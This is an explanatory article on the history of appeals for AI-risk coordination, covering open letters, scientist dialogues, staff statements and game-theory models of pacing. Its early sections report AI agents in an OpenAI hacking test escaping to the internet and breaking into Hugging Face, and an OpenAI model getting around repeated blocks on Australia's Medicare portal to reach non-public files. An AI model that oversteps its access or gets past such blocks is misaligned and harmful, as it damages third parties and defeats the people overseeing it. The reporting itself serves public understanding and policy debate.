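# Calls for government and industry leaders to coordinate on AI risk, and the history of such appeals

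## Why would rivals need to talk about AI risk?

Appeals for coordination on AI risk ask the people in charge of artificial intelligence to talk to one another and agree on limits. Scientists, company staff, chief executives and heads of government have made these appeals in open letters, statements, memoranda and essays. Most address either the governments with the largest AI industries, above all those of the United States and China, or the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These governments and companies compete with each other, so an appeal usually asks a rival to share information or give up an advantage. A rival might agree for two main reasons. One side could mistake the other's accident for an attack, and two sides that race only because each expects the other to race can both end up worse off than if they had held back.

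The risk of a mistaken attack became easier to picture in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, got into other organisations' computers. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions.

### Two break-ins and how the news travelled

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. The agents were not supposed to reach the open internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they reached it on 8 July, looked for material related to their test tasks, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

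Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, and that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model powered the system. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source and added that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two security teams connected. Hugging Face thus learned who was responsible nine days after the first compromise, and for about eight of those days OpenAI did not know either.

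OpenAI could have known sooner. On 27 June an alert led its responders to discover that agents in the same hacking test were using an internal software service to message each other and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy, told the vendor about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

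The Australian case began earlier but became known later. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it. The model found a way around the blocks and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account at a press conference in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026) and said investigators had so far found no sign that the model had reached anyone's personal information.

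Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government later tabled in parliament to trace, almost hour by hour, how news of the breach spread. OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact "low", told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access to the email. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

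The two delays had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so a direct line of communication would not have helped. In the Australian case, OpenAI had the facts for at least four weeks before it wrote to anyone in Canberra, and another week and a half passed inside the Australian government. A standing channel with known contacts at each end could have shortened both of these waits.

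High-level access to OpenAI was no substitute for being notified of the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology heads about working together on AI models. Yet Albanese described the email of 10 September as the first notification of any kind.

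Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI used a procedure designed for something else. Software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws in each other's products, and OpenAI followed it promptly on 6 July, when it wrote to the vendor of its compromised service. Its email to Services Australia also concerned a "security vulnerability" and went to the inbox for such reports, where staff handled it as a routine bug report. The more important fact was that an AI system had ignored a series of refusals and entered a government's computers, and there was no accepted routine for reporting that. After another episode, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour by models, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports.

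Everyone involved in these events was on friendly terms. Hugging Face and OpenAI are American firms that were soon investigating together, and Australia is an American ally that wants OpenAI's investment. The same sequence would look much worse if the target were a Chinese power company or an American port instead of the Medicare portal. The victim's engineers would see a skilled intrusion from foreign machines and, like Hugging Face's staff on 16 July, would not know who was behind it. Their government would have to decide how to respond, perhaps weeks before the developer worked out that its own test was to blame. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What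 to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him in an account of the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up.

### Two games

Many appeals go beyond avoiding misunderstandings and ask rivals to control how fast frontier AI advances. This is called pacing, and it can mean slowing down without stopping. Staff of AI companies used the word in the title of their statement "Pacing the Frontier". Whether talking helps with pacing depends on what each side wants, as two simple games from textbook game theory show. In both, powers A and B each choose to pace or to race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each cell.

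The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pace, it gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, it gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way, so both finish with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paced. Talking doesn't change this, because A does better by racing even if it fully believes B's promise to pace. It would then expect to get 4, compared with 2 if it thought B was lying.

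A penalty for cheating can change the outcome. Suppose A and B agree to pace, each has a probability q of catching the other if it races, and a cheat who is caught loses F. Racing against a pacer is now worth 4 − qF on average, and pacing is worth 3, so the agreement holds when qF is greater than 1. If the penalty is 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating, but if it is 10, they need to catch only a little more than a tenth. Better inspection and heavier penalties can substitute for each other, but the agreement collapses if either the chance of detection or the penalty is zero. This is why proposals for AI agreements put so much emphasis on verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another keeps its promise.

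The two sides can also punish cheating themselves, without a court, if they face the same choice again and again. If one side cheats and the other never cooperates with it again, the cheat gains 1 once but loses 1 in every later round (the difference between 3 and 2). If cheating is reliably detected, that penalty is enough to sustain pacing as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This remedy may not suit AI, though, because someone who expects the winner of the race to gain a permanent lead does not expect many later rounds.

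The second game is an assurance game.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the best result for either side is that both pace. Neither gains by cheating on a partner who is pacing, since that would turn a 4 into a 3, but A risks pacing alone and getting 0. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pacing is better when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, A will race (2.5 against 2) even though it would prefer that both pace, and at p = 0.8 it will pace (3.2 against 2.8). Credible contact can lead both sides to pace, without any punishment, by raising each side's estimate that the other will pace above 2/3.

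Even in the assurance game, a power that has privately decided to race gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side paces. It therefore has good reason to promise to pace, so a promise alone is weak evidence of its intentions. Contact is more credible when it includes something a racer would be reluctant to offer, such as a visit to a laboratory, advance notice of a large training run or an admission of an embarrassing accident.

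The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if qF is 2 and the penalty falls only on a side that races while the other keeps its word. Racing against a pacer then yields 2, less than the 3 from pacing together, but racing is still the best reply to a racer. Pacing is the better choice once p exceeds 1/2. Verification can therefore create a situation in which reassurance works, but the rivals still need to talk to reassure each other.

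People disagree about which of the two games describes AI, largely because they disagree about the value of winning alone. Suppose that a lone racer gets 5 if its systems stay under control and −5 if they do not, and that the other numbers of the first game stay the same. If the chance of losing control is c, racing alone is worth 5 − 10c on average. Someone who puts c at 10% expects 4 and is back in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who puts it at 30% expects 2, sees nothing to gain from cheating and is in an assurance game. The switch comes at 20%, and no experiment has settled whether the real chance is higher or lower. Views about the prize matter as much, because a leader who expects lasting military superiority will tolerate a larger c than one who expects a rival to catch up within months. Some people think neither game applies because the dangers are slight and the benefits of speed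 are large. In that case, both sides racing is the best outcome, and there is no coordination problem for an appeal to solve.

The two powers may also have different preferences. Suppose A's are those of an assurance game, so it would slow down if it trusted B to do the same, while B prefers to race whatever A does. B will then race whatever A tells it, and A would be right to doubt B's assurances. The subject of the talks matters too. Warning a rival about a runaway AI agent looks much more like an assurance game than negotiating the pace of development does, because neither government gains from a conflict that began by mistake. Such a warning has a drawback, since it reveals what a developer's unreleased models can do and where its controls failed. But it seems reasonable to expect talks alone to achieve more on accidents than on pace.

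### Kinds of contact

The most visible contact is between leaders, at a summit or by telephone. Leaders can commit a state in ways their subordinates cannot, but they meet rarely and seldom handle technical detail. Officials discuss that detail in official dialogue, known to diplomats as Track 1, where all participants speak for their governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, former officials and other private individuals from rival states. They can suggest ideas that no minister could openly propose, but they cannot make commitments for their governments. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both serving officials and private participants.

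A hotline is a channel that governments reserve for urgent messages, usually between leaders or defence ministries. An incident channel has a narrower purpose: telling another government about a serious event, such as an AI system breaking into outside computers. Either can exist formally and still be of little use. The investor Stephen Wu told the AFP news agency that the real questions about the American–Chinese arrangement are whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". The Medicare email address was real, but it failed on the second point because the person at the other end checked it once a day.

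Companies can contact each other directly, as OpenAI's security team did when it called Hugging Face's on 20 July about a shared problem. Contact between a company and a government may be required by law or arranged voluntarily, but in Canberra's case it depended on an email and some luck. Rival states need this contact too, because the company that built a runaway agent will probably be the first to know about it, and its government cannot use a hotline to warn the other until the company has told it.

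### Six steps for judging an appeal

Organisers of appeals tend to count signatures. A better measure is how far an appeal gets along the following steps.

1. Received: the people it addresses, or their offices, know of it.
2. Answered: they reply to the substance, in public or in private.
3. Meeting held: the parties whom the appeal asked to talk do meet, with AI on the agenda.
4. Channel set up: they create a standing arrangement, with known people at each end.
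5. Channel used: someone sends a real message through it.
6. Conduct changed: a government or company does something that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model, disclosing an accident or letting inspectors in.

Albanese's complaint to Altman was a phone call about one incident and not an appeal in this sense, but it is a convenient test case. Altman received it in person and, by Albanese's account, accepted that the notification had fallen short. A meeting of sorts followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney; Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That would be the sixth step, though the only evidence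 for it is the company's word, and it came before the fourth. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the affair. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the decision, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), says that Australia will require companies to report incidents, but the recommendation it quotes asks the government only to "consider" a mandatory scheme with deadlines.

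The sixth step is the hardest to establish because leaders and companies change course for many reasons. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, eight days before Albanese's call to Altman, so the call cannot have prompted it, even though the two might seem connected.

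## What have researchers and public figures asked leaders to do about AI?

Between 2015 and late 2026, scientists, former heads of government, economists and campaigners published more than a dozen prominent appeals about AI. People outside company management organised them, though company executives signed some. Few asked rival leaders to talk to each other. Most asked for research, attention, a pause or a ban, and the requests became more specific over time.

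### Research first, then cooperation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the first widely signed letter in 2015. The organisers wrote that because AI could bring great benefits, "it is important to research how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter was aimed mainly at AI researchers and eventually drew 11,251 signatures. Nobody had to give up an advantage to comply, and the institute met part of the request itself later that year by giving about $7 million, mostly donated by Elon Musk, to 37 research teams.

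In January 2017 the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar, in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The one on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It came with no meeting, date or penalty for ignoring it, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals could endorse it and still do better by racing. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. By 2023 the institute complained that the careful planning the principles called for was "not happening".

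### The six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit.

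The letter became public a week later. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, signed on 29 March along with hundreds of others, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The number of signatories eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, added by pranksters after the embargoed letter leaked.

Critics raised several objections to the letter, and its organisers answered many of them in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

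One complaint was that nobody could enforce a pause. Bill Gates told Reuters that he did not see who could stop or whether every country would agree to do so. It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers proposed measuring power by the total computation used in training and applying the pause above a threshold. But OpenAI had declined to publish how much computation GPT-4 used, so outsiders did not know where the threshold lay, and no inspector had a right to check.

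A second group thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do and so gave it free advertising. The organisers replied that many leading scientists considered human-level AI achievable, but admitted that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". They added that people could misuse existing systems, and cited a drug-discovery model that researchers had used in 2022 to generate designs for chemical weapons. That danger is real, but it is a weak argument for this pause, which would have left every existing model in use.

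Other critics said that talk of future minds distracted from present harms such as discrimination and the concentration of economic power. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper by some of these critics, appears in the letter's first footnote. The organisers answered that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act. The letter's requests for independent auditing and legal liability for harm support that answer, since both measures would help with present and future harms. However, its main request did not address systems already on the market.

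The organisers thought a six-month pause would be too short for other countries to catch up. In the same document, however, they conceded that building the necessary oversight would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause had to last until the oversight was ready, other countries might have had time to catch up.

Others found the request too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, declined to sign and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt.

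These exchanges stemmed from a disagreement about what the companies wanted. The organisers believed that the laboratories "would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. They were describing an assurance game, in which each party will cooperate if it is confident that the others will. If they were right, the most useful next step would have been a meeting of the laboratories, but the letter named no convenor or date for one.

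None of the leading companies announced a pause in the six months after the letter. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In December it unveiled Gemini and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported, so Google had very probably been training a system that the proposed pause would have covered. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic and Meta released new models the same month, though these were generally weaker than GPT-4 and the pause would have allowed them.

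OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, so this is poor evidence that the letter changed OpenAI's plans. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before releasing them, but they did not promise to stop training. Of the six steps for judging an appeal, the letter clearly reached the second, because executives and officials answered it in public, but there is no good evidence that it reached the sixth, a change in conduct.

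### Appeals for attention

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It was addressed to no one and proposed no action, which helps to explain why the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had agreed to pause. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September.

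On 15 February 2024, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, released a joint letter to heads of government. It complained that "our leaders are not responding with the wisdom and urgency required" (The Elders, 2024). Duncan (2024), in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, counted more than 130 initial signatories, including the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. The signatories asked for "long-view leadership", meaning decisions made with more than the next election in mind. The letter covered climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, so a leader could respond to it without doing anything about AI.

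Two years later the group made another appeal, this time about AI alone. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI experts in asking governments to manage the technology "with an urgency that reflects both scientific evidence and public concern". A separate assembly of Nobel laureates and more than 200 participants linked AI to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that AI experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

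On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates released a short statement asking governments, businesses and policymakers to prepare immediately for an economic change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster (summarised in the law firm CMS's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). One signatory, the economist Anton Korinek, wrote that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". Job losses were a particular concern. This request requires less international coordination than a pause in AI development, because a government can support displaced workers even if its rivals do not.

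Leaders received conflicting advice in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a run of appeals that month, including the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive. Meanwhile, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open-source AI models.

### Chinese and Western scientists write together

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are an unofficial, or Track 2, process. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first meeting with two Chinese colleagues, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety.

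The 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement asked governments to create "an international coordination process for advanced AI". The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement also asked governments to track AI incidents within their own countries, require independent audits and make developers register their most capable models. It asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

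At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists drew up red lines, meaning things that an agreement would forbid outright. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions to increase its power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
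- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The scientists also suggested a way to enforce these rules. Governments would register large training runs, international auditors would check each country's regulations, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This is a serious attempt to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because registration and audits make cheating easier to detect, and the loss of market access penalizes it. But the United States and China, the countries whose compliance matters most, would also be the hardest for others to shut out.

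In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without a human directing them. This is close to what the Beijing text would forbid, but the attack showed that the wording needed more work. Whether the text would forbid it depends on what counts as "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the signatories had not set a figure.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, asks each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would work together through an international body to report incidents and prepare a global contingency plan. The signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety even while competing over capabilities. They also called for research into ways for states to eventually verify one another's claims, including audits of companies and mechanisms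 built into AI chips.

A network of such authorities could have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI had told an American authority, which could then have called its Australian counterpart.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, signed its statement with more than 20 others. They warned that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Many of them had proposed a red line on deception at the Beijing meeting sixteen months earlier to prevent this kind of behaviour. In Shanghai they repeated the request for red lines and added that compliance should be verifiable.

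The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to attacks by people using AI. The signatories warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked states to recognise this as a common threat and commit to working together to prevent it. The subject is a shrewd choice for rivals, since neither the United States nor China gains when criminals can attack power stations.

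The organisers brought these texts to officials, at least in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues and reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Its accounts of the first four dialogues do not mention any serving American official. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports Zhang's claim that many governments, including China's, used the statements in writing policies and regulations. He may well be right, but he helped found the dialogues and did not name a policy in that remark.

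### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the annual gathering of world leaders at the United Nations, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, turned the scientists' idea into a public campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" and have it in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

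More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the number later passed 300. They include 11 former heads of state and ministers, as well as senior staff at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

The organisers deliberately left open which lines governments should draw. Their examples include AI command of nuclear arsenals, mass surveillance and the impersonation of humans, some of which appear in The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI red lines* (2025). eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* says the letter demands no concrete next steps and only suggests routes to a treaty. This probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also left diplomats to settle what to ban and how to enforce it in about 15 months.

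Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) doubted from the start that the United States and China would slow down to adopt red lines, and compared the long series of appeals to "experts screaming into the void". The organisers seem to have aimed for less than the letter's wording implies. The letter calls for governments to have finished talks, but the organisers' suggested timetable would only start them. By the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch negotiations in a joint statement.

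By late November 2026 the deadline looked almost certain to pass without the agreement. In its account of its first months, the campaign lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20, but none of this is a commitment by any state. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. They report holding an event in Delhi during the summit but do not claim that governments endorsed anything.

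Autonomous weapons are the clearest test, because the campaign includes a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control among its examples, and states have discussed the subject for well over a decade. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that three days later Guterres asked for safeguards by late 2027.

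Despite the failure in Geneva, governments may still be able to agree on some other red lines. Military powers want autonomous weapons and expect to lose something by giving them up. It is much harder to see what a government would lose by forbidding AI systems that help terrorists design a pathogen. But governments would have to negotiate such a ban separately, and there was too little time to reach a treaty by the end of 2026.

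### A ban, a coalition and an air gap

In October 2025, a month after the Red Lines launch, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The 2023 pause would have ended after six months unless someone extended it, whereas this prohibition would stay until its opponents had met both conditions, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The text does not specify who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would recognise superintelligence early enough to stop it. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. No government with a leading AI industry has adopted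 the ban.

Around 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute, another supporter, describes the coalition as demanding that "AI serve humanity, not the reverse". Earlier appeals relied on the authority of scientists and former leaders. Unions and churches have members who vote, which may matter more to politicians, but the demand is so general that it is difficult to say what would satisfy it.

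The break-ins of 2026 prompted a far more technical request from 463 AI experts in 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. In a letter published in October, they asked the organisations that develop, use and test AI models capable of hacking to keep them by default on air-gapped computers, isolated from the internet and other outside networks. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, they also want an international body, set up in consultation with governments, to write standards for connecting these models more safely. Companies would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

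An effective air gap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face. Isolation has drawbacks, since many useful tasks require internet access and offline testing teaches a developer less about how a model behaves online. The signatories accept these drawbacks and treat isolation as a starting point that better methods would replace. But a company that isolates its models may fall behind competitors that don't, so even this engineering request raises a coordination problem.

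### Who asked rivals to talk?

The table gives the number of signatories at launch where it is known. FLI stands for the Future of Life Institute.

| Date | Organisers | Signatories | Addressee | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | 11,251 in all | AI researchers | Research on safe, beneficial AI | Grants to 37 teams |
| January 2017 | FLI | Conference participants | AI developers | Cooperate on safety standards | Endorsement by California's legislature |
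| March 2023 | FLI | Hundreds; 31,810 in all | AI laboratories, then governments | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | No leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 | None named | Make extinction risk a priority | Von der Leyen quoted it |
| October 2023 to April 2026 | IDAIS | 19 at Ditchley | Governments and developers | Coordination, red lines, incident reporting, verification | Meetings with Chinese officials |
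| February 2024 | The Elders and FLI | More than 130 | World leaders | Long-view leadership on four threats | A second appeal in 2026, on AI alone |
| September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | More than 200 | Governments | Red lines agreement by end of 2026 | Workshops; deadline close to lapsing |
| October 2025 | FLI | More than 134,000 in all | None named | Conditional ban on superintelligence | No ban by a leading AI power |
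| March 2026 | Coalition including FLI | About 40 organisations | None named | Keep humans in charge of AI | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Economists and others | More than 200 | Governments, businesses and policymakers | Prepare for rapid economic change | Unclear |
| October 2026 | AI experts | 463 | Developers and governments | Air gaps and an international body | Too recent to judge |

Only the IDAIS texts clearly ask governments to set up lasting contact with each other, and they direct this request more to safety authorities than to presidents. The Asilomar principle and the pause letter call for cooperation between developers. The experts who wrote in October 2026 want companies to report to an international body, which could pass warnings across borders but would not connect two governments directly. The Red Lines campaign and the Statement on Superintelligence seek rules, while the extinction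 statement, the Elders' letters and the economists' text mainly try to draw attention to their concerns. An agreement on rules would require talks, but the campaigners left governments to arrange them. None of the requests quoted here names the American and Chinese leaders or proposes a hotline.

Appeals have become more specific over time, most clearly those from AI scientists. In 2015 they asked for more research, and by 2024 they were describing a body with specific duties. The 2025 campaign gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines. Politicians and economists continued to publish general appeals in 2026, perhaps because broad coalitions can agree that a problem is urgent more easily than they can agree on an institution. It is easier to judge whether governments have met a deadline than whether a leader has shown long-view leadership.

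In September 2024, the Venice signatories asked for incident reporting between national authorities. Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which partly matches that request. The request may have contributed to the agreement, but the summer's break-ins are a more obvious cause.

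## What have AI companies and their staff asked for?

Frontier AI companies publicly committed to restraint years before their leaders asked the industry to slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI alone would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious, so nobody else could hold it to the clause.

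In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which members share safety research and information about threats. They did not promise to hold back any models. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own models. In its statement on the next summit, in Paris, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but wanted governments to enforce transparency about the companies' plans.

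Competition weakens promises of this kind. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This makes sense for one company, because its restraint protects nobody if the danger comes from a rival's model. But if every company adopts the same clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had proposed nearly the opposite, with all developers pausing when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. That requires an agreement among competitors, which is legally awkward in the United States.

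### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its own models were the source of the Hugging Face break-in, staff of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

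Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, this one is addressed to someone and makes a proposal, though a modest one. The signatories want the means to slow down later, but Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. It also does not describe those means, name China or set a date.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later reached 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day, has 867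 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic accounts for 533 of these 1,134 entries, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191, Meta for 62 and all other employers combined for 18.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate from LinkedIn figures that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. But the signatories included senior figures such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request as companies.

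The wording covered a wide range of views, as signatories' comments on the site show. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right target, and hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

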